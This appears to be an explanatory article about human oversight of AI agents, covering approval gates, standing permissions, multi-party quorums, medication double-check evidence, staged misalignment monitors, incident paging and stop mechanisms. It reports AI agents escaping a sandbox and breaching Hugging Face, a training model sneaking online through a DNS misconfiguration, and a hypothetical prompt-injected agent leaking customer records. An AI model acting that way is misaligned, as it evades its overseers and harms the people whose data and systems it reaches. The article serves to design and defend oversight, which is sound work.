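Editing a request can undo a check that the agent has already made. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* gives an example in which an employee asks for three days off and the agent confirms that five are available. If the employee changes the form to 100 days when the agent pauses for confirmation, the agent does not check again, and only the application's own rules can stop the request. AWS stopped accepting new customers for the service on 30 July 2026, but *Amazon Bedrock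 Agents Classic maintenance mode* describes an equivalent pause in its successor, AgentCore.

An amended payment is a new action with a new hash, so earlier approvals do not cover it. The software also needs to tell the agent about the change. Suppose the approver reduces the £48,200 payment to £20,000 because half the goods are missing. If the agent's task is still to pay the whole invoice, it might send the other £28,200. LangChain warns that large edits can lead a model to repeat a call or do something unexpected. Its newer approval mode sends the model a message that a reviewer replaced the call, with details of what ran instead and an instruction not to send the original again.

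The effect of an approver's answer depends on how the software handles it. When a Claude Code user selects "No" and adds a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and continues working, whereas a plain "No" to the main agent stops its turn. According to Anthropic's documentation, a comment on "Yes" reaches the agent only after the action has run, so "yes, but leave out the March files" would come too late. LangChain has a "respond" option for answering an agent's questions, but warns reviewers in its documentation not to use it to refuse an action. The model treats the reply as a successful result, and might conclude that a refused payment went through.

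The approver can also take over by phoning the supplier on a known number and paying through the bank's website. Somebody then has to tell the agent that the invoice has been paid, or it may ask to pay it again.

### When nobody answers

AWS advises setting a time limit on every approval request. If the limit expires, the request should pass to a second reviewer or the agent should fall back on a safe default, so that an absent reviewer doesn't hold it up indefinitely. For most actions that need approval, the safe default is to do nothing, as IMDA advises. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends the same for cybersecurity agents when a review times out.

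Doing nothing can also cause harm. If an agent requests approval to disconnect a server that an intruder is using, refusing by default gives the intruder more time. Organisations can prepare for this with a "break-glass" procedure, which lets someone act without the usual approval. For such procedures, UT Austin recommends stronger identity checks, fuller logs, and a review afterwards.

A substitute needs the same evidence as the first approver and enough time to read it. If the shop's finance manager has until 15:00 to decide, the deputy should get a new request with a later deadline, rather than the few minutes left on the old one. The deputy would need a new request anyway under Schrock's draft, because each request names its approver. The draft also limits a substitute's authority to what the original approver holds, so a manager who can approve £50,000 cannot authorise a deputy to approve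 £100,000. Schrock acknowledges that the software does not yet enforce this limit. The organisation must set out in its policy who approves requests, since an agent that could choose for itself might send them to whoever was most likely to agree.

### How "don't ask again" turns one decision into many

A standing permission approves future actions along with the present one. Claude Code's prompt for running a project's tests includes the option "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule covers every command that starts with "npm test". Claude Code saves the rule for later sessions anywhere in the same code repository, but permission to edit files ends with the session.

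The rule matches a command's wording, not its effect. "npm test" runs whatever the project's files define as its tests, so if the agent later changes those files, the same command can do something quite different. Broader rules are riskier, such as the one covering every Python command, which auto mode suspends.

Claude Code has some protection against this. It offers a standing permission only when the prompt can show everything the permission would allow. An organisation can also write rules that always require a prompt, and these override any permission a user has saved.

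In OpenAI's kit for building agents, an approval normally covers a single tool call. A developer can instead set it to cover all later calls to that tool until the run ends. With a payment tool, someone who approved £48,200 to one supplier would then also have approved any later payment in that run, whatever the amount or recipient. The kit stores the decision with the run's saved state.

Developers can also create standing permissions by deciding in advance which calls need no review. In LangChain's software, they can write a condition that makes a tool pause only for certain inputs. The software tests the condition again when the agent resumes, and if the result has changed to "no review needed", it runs the tool and ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. Suppose the shop requires approval for payments only outside office hours. The agent requests approval at 8:50 and the reviewer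 rejects the payment at 9:05, but the payment still goes through because the office is now open. LangChain therefore tells developers to use conditions that always give the same result for the same call.

*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes limiting a standing permission to a defined set of actions and a fixed budget. A signature alone doesn't enforce the budget. If two copies of a payment service both read a remaining balance of £5,000, each could pay £4,000, and the shop would spend £8,000. The proposal prevents this by reserving the money in a shared record before each payment. The approver still agrees to payments they haven't seen, but the budget caps the agent's total spending.

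## Requiring more than one approver

A single approver can be careless, misled or dishonest, and an attacker can take over their account. For the most serious actions, organisations therefore often use multi-party authorisation, a rule that an action runs only after two or more different people approve it. The rule can stop one dishonest or compromised person from acting alone, which depends mainly on how well software enforces it. It can also catch mistakes if the extra approvers really check, but the evidence that they do is much weaker.

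### From missile keys to production servers

The best-known example is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. In American missile launch centres, two officers had to turn their keys together, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both. Banks apply the same principle to vaults and large payments. Typically one employee enters a payment and another releases it, so stealing the money takes an accomplice. The EU's AI Act also requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches.

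Software companies mostly follow the banks' practice. A colleague must approve an engineer's change before it reaches the live system. Google gives several reasons in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, its book on running large computer systems. The colleague may notice a mistake. An employee who wants to do harm risks discipline, because someone else will see the request. An outsider who has taken over one account must take over another, or write a change that looks harmless enough to pass review. The approvals also leave a record for investigators.

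Google distinguishes between approving one precise operation and approving broad access, such as membership of a group that can reach production systems. Broad approval is easier to set up, but the approver can't know what a colleague will do with that access. Broad approval is riskier still for an agent, which could take hundreds of actions before the access expires.

### How a quorum works

A quorum is the number of approvals an action needs. It is usually written as M-of-N, meaning approval from any M of the N people entitled to give it. The online shop might require two of its three directors to approve any payment above £25,000.

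Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, sets out the logic in detail. Like Schrock's other drafts, this is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted. Each approver signs the hash of the same action, and software then checks that:

- every signature is valid and covers this exact action
- every signer is on the policy's list, in the role the list gives them
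- the signers are different people with different keys, and none of them requested the action
- there are enough signers, and all of them signed within a set time of the first, by default 15 minutes.

The action does not run if any check fails or the software can't read part of the evidence, and an incomplete quorum gives the agent no authority.

The ban on approving your own request is called separation of duties, and agents make it harder to apply. If the shop's finance manager tells the agent to pay a supplier, the agent submits the request on the manager's behalf. Software that records only the agent as the requester would let the manager be one of the two approvers, so only one other person would review the payment. The shop therefore has to record who gave the agent its task.

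Requiring different keys catches one device registered under two names, but not one person who has registered two devices under two names. The organisation therefore also needs to check people's identities when it enrols them.

A quorum can be more useful if its approvers have different roles. Schrock's example requires approval from a programme officer, an authorising official and an inspector general. In the shop, a purchasing manager might know that the supplier hasn't changed banks, while a finance manager would know whether the invoice was due. Two finance managers would be more likely to overlook the same thing.

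Some policies also fix the order of approvals. For example, a director may see only payments that the finance manager has already accepted. In earlier versions of Schrock's draft, each approver signed a reference to the previous approver's request. This didn't prove the order, because someone could prepare all the requests in advance and collect the signatures in reverse order. The September 2026 version has an optional stricter mode in which each approver signs a hash of the previous approver's completed signature, which doesn't exist until that person has signed. This still doesn't show that the later approver read or understood the earlier decision.

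### Emergency override

Requiring two people to approve a change can delay an urgent repair at night. The British bank Monzo (2023) describes one solution. Its engineers normally change infrastructure through an automated process, with colleagues reviewing the code. When an incident calls for a change that the process doesn't cover, two engineers can temporarily raise their privileges together, so the emergency route still requires a second person.

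A break-glass procedure goes further and lets one person act alone, with a review afterwards. Organisations can still limit the damage that person can do. For emergency repairs, Google describes sending an administrator's commands through a closely monitored machine and allowing connections only to the relevant servers. Emergency access can also expire automatically.

Someone who did not use the override should review each use soon enough to reverse a bad decision. Without that review, the override becomes an easy way around the rule. Agents should not be able to invoke the override themselves, since a blocked agent may look for another route to its goal.

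### What AI companies require

AI companies use multi-party authorisation to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In its 2025 report on ASL-3, a set of stricter safeguards, Anthropic describes "two-party control" over access to the weights. To get access, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and obtain a second person's authorisation. The access expires automatically.

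Anthropic says it aims to make the takeover of one account less likely to expose the model weights. Its ASL-3 standard excludes the risk from employees who can already request access to the weights. The company also requires additional reviews for some changes to sensitive code, and uses Claude to help with routine ones.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval among the controls on unreleased weights. OpenAI's older post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes an internal service that sends access requests to the approvers named in a policy and sets an expiry time for sensitive access. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that the company also required several approvals for infrastructure changes.

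Google applies the equivalent control to the software that runs in its data centres. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains that an employee acting alone should not be able to affect user data without authorisation and a justification, whether the employee is malicious, has lost control of an account or was given access by mistake.

These companies designed the rules for employees, but the rules also constrain an agent that works through an employee's account, as long as the agent can't supply the second approval.

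In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would introduce a similar rule, requiring junior and mid-level engineers to have a more senior engineer sign off AI-assisted changes. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) attributes the plan to an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president. Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which had taken inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

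Amazon seems to have planned extra checks. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. According to NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, Business Insider reported that the policy was temporary and covered about 335 systems. Amazon may have tightened checks on critical systems regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the change.

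In December 2025, misconfigured access controls interrupted a service that helps Amazon's cloud customers track their spending. Amazon acknowledges that it then made peer review mandatory for production access.

A senior engineer's approval might not have prevented the outage that began with the wiki page. It would have helped only if the engineer knew the page was out of date or took the time to check.

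### Stopping one dishonest or compromised person

When an action requires two approvers, a hijacked agent can't complete it alone, and neither can a thief with one stolen key. A dishonest employee has to recruit or deceive a colleague. Schrock says explicitly that this makes an attack harder but not impossible. The two approvers can still collude, or an attacker can coerce both. Even then, their signatures would show investigators whose keys approved the action.

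Attackers may also be able to compromise both approvers in the same way. Google points out that if everyone uses the same centrally managed type of workstation, an attacker who can break into one can probably break into several. Its solution, which it calls "three-factor authorisation", is to have the person making a very risky request confirm it on a phone with tighter security. This protects against widespread compromise of workstations but not against a dishonest employee, so Google suggests combining it with approval by a second person.

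Google warns that multi-party approval has little value if approvers can't say no. An engineer may not want to reject a suspicious request from a manager, especially if the manager is standing beside them. Google suggests letting approvers refer such cases to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of all approvals.

Splitting a secret, such as a password, among several people is a weaker safeguard than it may appear. Schrock notes that combining enough pieces shows only that someone had them, not that several people examined the action.

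### How many mistakes extra reviewers should catch

Suppose each reviewer has a probability p of catching a dangerous request, and a single objection stops the action. One reviewer misses the danger with probability 1 − p. If n reviewers work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one catches it is:

catch rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
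|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 25.4% | 35.5% |
| 40% | 64% | 78.4% |
| 70% | 91% | 97.3% |

In research on the permission prompts of coding agents, people caught 13.6% of dangerous requests. At that rate, it would take five independent reviewers to catch half of them and sixteen to catch 90%. Making requests clearer could help more than adding reviewers. If it raised one person's catch rate to 40%, that person would catch more than three people together would at 13.6% each.

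Quorums can break the assumption that one objection is enough. Suppose the software asks all three of the shop's directors and accepts any two approvals. A dangerous payment then fails only if at least two directors object. With p at 13.6%, the chance of that is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 5.0%

This is worse than the 13.6% for a single approver. The 2-of-3 quorum still prevents one dishonest director from making a payment alone, but it lets two careless directors outvote the one who noticed the problem.

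If extra approvers are there to catch mistakes, a refusal should stop the action until somebody has looked into the objection. In Schrock's draft, a refusal is final for the approver who gives it and leaves signed evidence. The organisation carrying out the action still has to decide how much weight to give one refusal.

### Why approvers are rarely independent

Reviewers are independent if one person's failure to notice a problem doesn't make the others more likely to miss it. People who approve the same agent's actions usually have too much in common to be independent.

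If the request for the £48,200 payment to Harlow Packaging does not mention that the bank account is new, anyone who relies on the request will miss the warning sign, however many people the shop asks. If half of all dangerous requests hide the problem in this way, and each reviewer catches 80% of the rest, one reviewer catches 40% overall. The formula predicts 64% for two reviewers and 78% for three. The true figures would be 48% and just under 50%, and no number of extra reviewers could raise the total above 50%.

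Approvers can all make the same mistake if they read a summary written by the agent or another model instead of the underlying records. If they share a screen, a faulty display misleads everyone looking at it. On a call, they also hear each other's opinions before they have formed their own.

Approvers may also put in less effort because someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. Suppose each of two people would catch 40% of dangerous requests alone but only 20% when paired. Together they would catch 36%, slightly less than either would alone. Schrock warns that a larger quorum can spread responsibility until no member feels that their own decision matters.

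For high-value actions with ordered approvals, Schrock's draft recommends showing each approver the earlier decisions. This helps to expose malicious software that shows different people different versions of a request, but a colleague's "yes" may also encourage the next person to agree. An organisation could avoid most of this trade-off by hiding the decisions until everyone has responded and then, before the action runs, comparing what each person saw.

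### What happens when two nurses check a medicine

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the details without knowing the first nurse's answer, while in a "primed" check, the second nurse already knows what answer to expect.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on children's wards. The nurses nearly always did the double-checks required by hospital policy, but these were rarely independent. Primed checks were common and had no benefit over checks by one nurse in the number or severity of errors.

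Results were more encouraging when nurses double-checked a dose without being required to. Errors were then less likely and less serious, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study. But the study was observational, so it can't establish that the second check prevented errors. Those nurses may have been more attentive because they had chosen to check, or they may have had more time or been giving different medicines.

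In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies and concluded that the evidence on double-checking was insufficient. Ten of the studies were observational, two were randomised controlled trials, and one was a randomised trial in a simulated setting. Of the three they rated as good quality, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often staff followed the procedure. None of the 13 examined patient harm in connection with double-checking, and only three reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones.

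An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one checker and 2.12 with two, although the original researchers questioned whether the difference mattered clinically.

That is 0.86 fewer errors per 1,000 medicines. Double-checks in Westbrook's study took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Together, these figures give about 124 hours of checking for each error prevented. This is only a rough guide to how much time a weak second check can take, because the studies may have counted errors differently.

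The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which advises hospitals on preventing medication errors, still supports double-checking. Its reply to Koyama and colleagues, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, accepts that good studies are lacking and recommends using the checks judiciously. Without such studies, organisations using agents can't learn from hospitals how much benefit to expect, but this doesn't show that truly independent checks fail.

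A completed checklist may also hide how little was checked. *Opioid Room of Horrors* reports on a simulation in which hospital staff had to find planted errors and give an opioid safely. The median participant carried out only one of the double-check's seven items. The most common item was checking the dose, which 48% did. Fewer than 30% carried out any other single item.

### When a second inspector helps

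Laboratory experiments can separate these effects more cleanly. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), participants searched simulated breast X-rays for the letter E, hidden in visual noise among similar-looking Fs. Of the 320 images, 10% contained an E. In the first experiment, 20 people believed they were working alone, while 40 believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. The second inspectors could not see what the first had found.

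People who worked alone found 39.8% of the targets. Pairs found 70.9% when Cymek combined the first and second inspectors' results. By the formula, two independent people at the solo rate would find 63.7% (the paper gives 64.9%, apparently an arithmetic slip). The pairs did better because their members individually found slightly more than the solo group, a difference that could be due to chance. At the members' own rates, the formula gives about 73%, close to the pairs' actual result. The pairs took about twice as much inspection time and raised nearly twice as many false alarms.

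In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw the first inspectors' marks. They spent significantly less time searching, but found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs still outperformed people working alone.

The earlier studies Cymek reviews had less reassuring results for two people watching a system at once. Two aviation studies found that pairs caught no more autopilot failures than individuals did. In simulations of a chemical plant, each person checked fewer automated decisions when they had a partner. In one of these simulations, the pair together checked no more than one person alone.

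The first reviewer's reliability can also affect how carefully the second one checks. People who reviewed a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, but this did not happen after a less reliable colleague. A second approver might be less careful in the same way after a senior engineer or a trusted AI reviewer has accepted an action.

Cymek's participants worked for about an hour on a task with a clear right answer, whereas an approver may go weeks without seeing a harmful action and has to judge what the user meant as well as what the command does. The blinded result may therefore be too optimistic for agent approvals. But approval software can hide one approver's answer from another more reliably than two nurses at the same bedside can hide theirs.

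### Delay and absent approvers

A second approver adds waiting time, since the action can't run until the slower person answers. If the approvers must respond in order, the waits add up because each person can't begin until the previous one has finished. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double-Checking* lists being unable to find a second nurse as one of the main barriers to double-checking, along with interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the check isn't necessary.

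A longer list of eligible approvers helps. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of answering within 15 minutes, independently of the others:

| Rule | Chance that enough people answer in time |
|---|---|
| One named approver | 80% |
| Both of two | 64% |
| Any two of three | 90% |
| All three | 51% |

In this example, approval by any two of three people is faster than approval by one named person, but the longer list creates two risks. A dishonest requester can seek out the two people least likely to object, and an approver who doesn't respond may assume that the others have checked the request. The shop could reduce both risks by having software choose two approvers at random and bring in the third only if one of them doesn't answer. A refusal would still block the payment.

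Keeping approvals open for longer also improves the odds of getting enough of them. Schrock's window closes 15 minutes after the first signature, to limit how long an attacker who has obtained one approval has to compromise another person. But 15 minutes may be too short for approvers in different time zones, or for a director who wants to phone the supplier. AWS supports much longer approvals by letting the agent's task wait in the background while several reviewers respond. If the developer's code for the wait stops the agent from answering the platform's health checks, AWS ends the session after 15 minutes.

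Schrock limits quorums to rare actions with serious consequences and recommends tracking how long people in each role take to sign and how often they refuse. An approval given seconds after the request appeared suggests that the person didn't review it. The organisation could then discount that signature and ask somebody else, though this would add another delay.

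## Paging, war rooms and the authority to stop agents

An alert, unlike an approval gate, leaves the agent running until somebody stops it. Organisations therefore need to be able to reach, within minutes and at any hour, people with the authority and the means to stop the agent.

### From the first alert to the restart

Suppose the online shop also has an agent that answers customer emails overnight. At 02:04 it starts copying customers' names and addresses to an outside file-sharing site, at 500 records a minute. The night might go like this:

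| Time | What happens | Records sent so far |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The monitor flags the uploads as severity 1 and pages the on-call engineer | 3,000 |
| 02:15 | Nobody has answered, so the paging software calls the backup engineer | 5,500 |
| 02:17 | The backup engineer acknowledges the page | 6,500 |
| 02:21 | The engineer opens a war room and brings in the security lead and the head of customer service | 8,500 |
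| 02:24 | The engineer revokes the agent's access to the customer database, and the uploads stop | 10,000 |
| 02:50 | The group finds that a customer's email contained hidden instructions, and decides to keep the agent off | 10,000 |
| 11:30 | The operations director approves a restart with no access to outside sites | 10,000 |

A page is an urgent alert to an on-call person, who has agreed to respond at once. Acknowledging the page marks it as taken, so the paging software doesn't call the next person on the list, but this has no effect on the agent. Between 02:17 and 02:24, the page looked under control on the shop's screens while another 3,500 records left.

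A war room is a live call, chat channel or physical room that brings together everyone needed for an urgent decision. The engineer in this example opened one before cutting off the agent, which was the wrong order. Containment, which means limiting the damage, can usually begin before anyone knows the cause. If the engineer had been allowed to revoke the agent's access without anyone else's approval, they could have done so at 02:17. The people on the call could then have worked on questions that one person couldn't settle, such as whether other agents had read the same email.

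If the engineer stops the agent by deleting its session, the uploads would end, but the record of why they began could be destroyed. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, treats collecting evidence and shutting down unwanted activity as two parts of the same response.

Restarting the agent is a separate decision from stopping it. The agent may have saved a plan that still includes the upload, and the email that caused the trouble is still in the inbox. If someone only restores its access, the agent could resume what it was doing.

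### Severity levels

The severity level determines whom the software wakes. The shop might use three:

| Level | What it covers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious harm that may be under way, or an agent that has got past a security limit | Page the on-call engineer at any hour, then open a war room |
| 2 | Harm that is limited or easy to reverse | Page the on-call engineer only |
| 3 | Odd behaviour with no apparent harm | Put it in a queue for the next working day |

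A person or software has to choose the level before anyone knows for certain what is happening. At 02:10 the monitor had detected only a large volume of data and an unfamiliar destination, and a planned transfer to a new supplier would have looked much the same. The level should therefore reflect what could plausibly be happening. The engineer can easily lower it later, but if a leak is first assigned level 3, nobody responds to it until morning.

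An incident's cause is a poor basis for setting its level. The three US agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits. They count actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, so the shop's leak would not qualify, but the same uploads would if the agent had made them on its own initiative. Investigators need that distinction to decide what to repair, but the engineer at 02:17 had no way to make it, and the records were leaking in either case.

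AI companies have had no common scale for rating the most serious incidents. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues considered situations where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system, with possibly catastrophic results. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in companies' published safety frameworks. Fifteen months later, NIST, NSA and CISA advised each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, including for near-misses, and still listed severity scores as an area for future work.

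Without a written threshold, whoever sees the first warning has to decide alone whether it justifies waking a dozen colleagues. If the last few warnings were false, waiting for more evidence will seem reasonable. A threshold such as "more than 1,000 customer records sent to an unapproved destination" is crude, but it removes that decision and is simple enough for a very tired engineer to apply.

Somani and colleagues also want developers to run regular exercises, as do the US agencies. A useful exercise for the shop would start with a harmless planted event and measure how long people take to acknowledge the page and to stop the agent. The shop might discover that the backup engineer has no permission to revoke the agent's access, which is better to learn before a real incident.

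### Who does what in the war room

Incident command, which Californian fire services developed in the 1970s, is a way of organising people who arrive at an emergency without a common boss. Its main rule is that only one person leads at a time.

The incident lead, often called the incident commander, makes the decisions and hands out the work. The lead shouldn't also search the logs, because someone absorbed in a technical problem easily loses track of the time and of what everybody else is doing. The lead doesn't need to be the most senior person on the call. If the shop's managing director joins at 02:40 and wants to take over, they should say so explicitly, so that two people aren't giving orders.

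Each investigator takes a specific question and a deadline for reporting back. One might establish what the agent sent, while another finds out who owns the file-sharing account. Incidents involving agents can need an unusual mix of people. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident notes that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Understanding it can take specialists in alignment (making models behave as intended), safety, security and the later stages of training.

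The note-taker records what the group knows, what it only suspects, and who decided what and when. Latecomers can read the notes instead of asking for a summary, and the operations director will need them before approving a restart. Someone else communicates with managers, customers and other affected companies so their questions don't reach the lead.

A small company can't fill all these roles at 2 a.m. Leading and investigating are the most important roles to keep separate, so if two people are available, one can lead, take notes and answer messages while the other investigates.

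### When a live channel is better than a queue

The engineer can see where the shop's uploads are going, the security lead knows whether the shop has approved that site, and the head of customer service knows whether anybody asked for an export. None of them can tell alone whether the uploads are legitimate.

When people coordinate by message, they have to wait for each answer, and each answer tends to raise another question. Three rounds at ten minutes each take half an hour, during which the agent could send another 15,000 records if nobody has stopped it. The same exchange might take three minutes on a call. People on a call can also correct a mistaken assumption before others act on it, and they are less likely to get in each other's way. Without a call, one engineer may restart the agent to clear the backlog of emails while another is trying to keep it off.

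A queue works better than a live channel when the request already contains the evidence. The finance manager deciding on the £48,200 supplier payment needs time to phone the supplier, and would gain little from having eight colleagues on a call. A live channel helps when the facts are incomplete and the deadline is short. Once the agent has stopped and the group understands what happened, the remaining work can go back to messages and ordinary meetings.

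### What a war room costs

Every war room interrupts other work, and most will be unnecessary if the alerts are imprecise. Suppose each severe alert takes eight people half an hour, or four hours of work in total. At 8% precision, as with the monitor in the earlier example, there are 11.5 false alerts for every real one, so the shop would spend 46 hours on false alarms for each real incident. At 50% precision, it would spend four. Paging one person first, and letting that person open the war room, takes less staff time but delays the response to a real emergency by a few minutes.

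A crowded war room is a problem even when the incident is real. Managers join to find out what is happening, engineers from other teams join in case they can help, and the people doing the work spend their time explaining it. The lead can move observers to a separate channel with regular updates and release anyone whose question has been answered.

A call also creates pressure to agree. If a senior engineer opens with "it's probably that backup job again", a junior colleague who has noticed something odd may keep quiet. The lead can ask each investigator to write down a view before the discussion starts, or hear from the most junior person first. This takes a minute or two, which is reasonable after containment but harder to justify before it.

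### OpenAI's August 2026 protocol

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a protocol with explicit time limits. It appeared a month after the company discovered the Hugging Face incident. The protocol requires monitoring of reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do) whenever they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After concluding on 7 August that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools.

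The monitoring starts with activation classifiers, which read a model's internal activity and run on every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use progressively more computing power. The investigators check the agent's tool calls, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards.

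Staging makes it affordable to check everything, because the expensive investigators see only a small share of the activity. But each stage can dismiss a real problem. If each of three stages forwards 95% of the real problems it receives, about 86% (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) reach a person.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it gives the alert the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish conclusively within the next 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

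Under OpenAI's rule, a team that has found nothing conclusive after half an hour should pause the agent. The team therefore needs evidence that it is safe to continue, whereas an ordinary on-call engineer stops a system after finding evidence of a problem. The rule guards against the common failure of investigating an ambiguous case while the agent keeps working.

If both time limits are used in full and the second starts when the page is sent, an hour passes between the monitor surfacing the problem and the decision to pause, plus whatever time the monitor needed to notice it. At the shop's 500 records a minute, that would be 30,000 records. These are outer limits, though, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the responders it pages can end the experiment themselves without waiting for the half hour to expire.

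The technical report also describes infrastructure OpenAI was building to terminate evaluations automatically if the people it paged did not respond "within a short period of time". Without it, an evaluation could keep running because everyone paged was asleep. As described, however, the automatic stop would not trigger if someone acknowledged the page but then couldn't decide what to do, so the pause would still depend on the team following the rule. A stricter design would start a timer when the alert goes out and cancel it only when somebody records a decision.

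Monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it, though OpenAI says the figure varies widely between workloads. OpenAI is not passing this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the four numbered layers that the staged system had by late October: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by the human response. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* explains that the investigative agent can read the full transcript and judge whether a person needs to intervene. The people on call therefore depend on a model's judgement to learn that they have a decision to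 make.

OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the new system and found that it would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the detectors would have caught the incident, but a replay can't test whether the people paged would have stopped the run.

A live case in September shows more about how people respond. A model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, to get online. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, during the training run. Both times were well within the August targets, although one incident can't show how reliably OpenAI meets them.

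In November OpenAI introduced a faster way to carry out a decision to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Control Room gives each job an ID, which the job sends with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks whether the job still has permission and rejects further requests once somebody revokes that permission. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent answers that lets the engine avoid querying Control Room every time.

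OpenAI put this check in the inference engine because research code is scattered across many projects and changes often. If each project had to build its own stop button, some would be missing or broken. A monitoring system can also send the stop request, so OpenAI can use Control Room for the kind of automatic termination it had planned.

The system cuts off the model, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying research process may keep running without new output. If an agent has already launched a script that copies files, responders may therefore have to stop the script separately or block its network access.

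These are the published times for each step:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Monitor flags the activity | Within 15 minutes in the September case |
| Alert goes out | Target of 30 minutes after the activity surfaces |
| A person starts reviewing | 3 minutes after the flag in the September case |
| Responders rule out a real problem or pause | 30 minutes |
| The stop takes effect | At most 35 seconds |

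Almost all the remaining delay comes before the stop. OpenAI is working to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but cutting ten minutes from the investigation would prevent far more damage.

OpenAI's broader *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks dangerous capabilities and prepares for them. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said on the day it published the August protocol that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. It was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it judged that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a wider account of its safeguards that includes a section on incident response and disclosure.

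People, as well as monitors, can raise an alarm. In September, OpenAI gave its researchers a way to report misaligned behaviour to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### How many alerts reach people

OpenAI said in March 2026 that its monitor for internal coding agents had raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts that required human review, and none at the highest level, according to LLMBase. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. Two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response, investigated the alerts.

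Anthropic sends its reviewers fewer cases, at a steadier rate. Its monitors examine records of internal use after the fact, and a second stage filters out false positives. Researchers then manually review about 50 trajectories (full records of an agent's steps) a week, according to a personal blog post about the company's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

At that rate, Anthropic's reviewers would take 20 weeks to reach 1,000. Both figures depend on how much activity each company monitors and where it sets the threshold, so they don't show which company's agents behave better. They do suggest that both companies filter out enough for people to read the rest. Reading fifty trajectories a week at half an hour each would take 25 hours, which a small team can manage.

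The numbers also reflect different purposes. A weekly batch of records helps researchers find patterns and improve safeguards, but it can't stop an agent in the middle of an action. OpenAI's August protocol is for the rare cases when someone has to act within the hour. An organisation probably needs both, and should keep urgent alerts out of the queue for weekly review.

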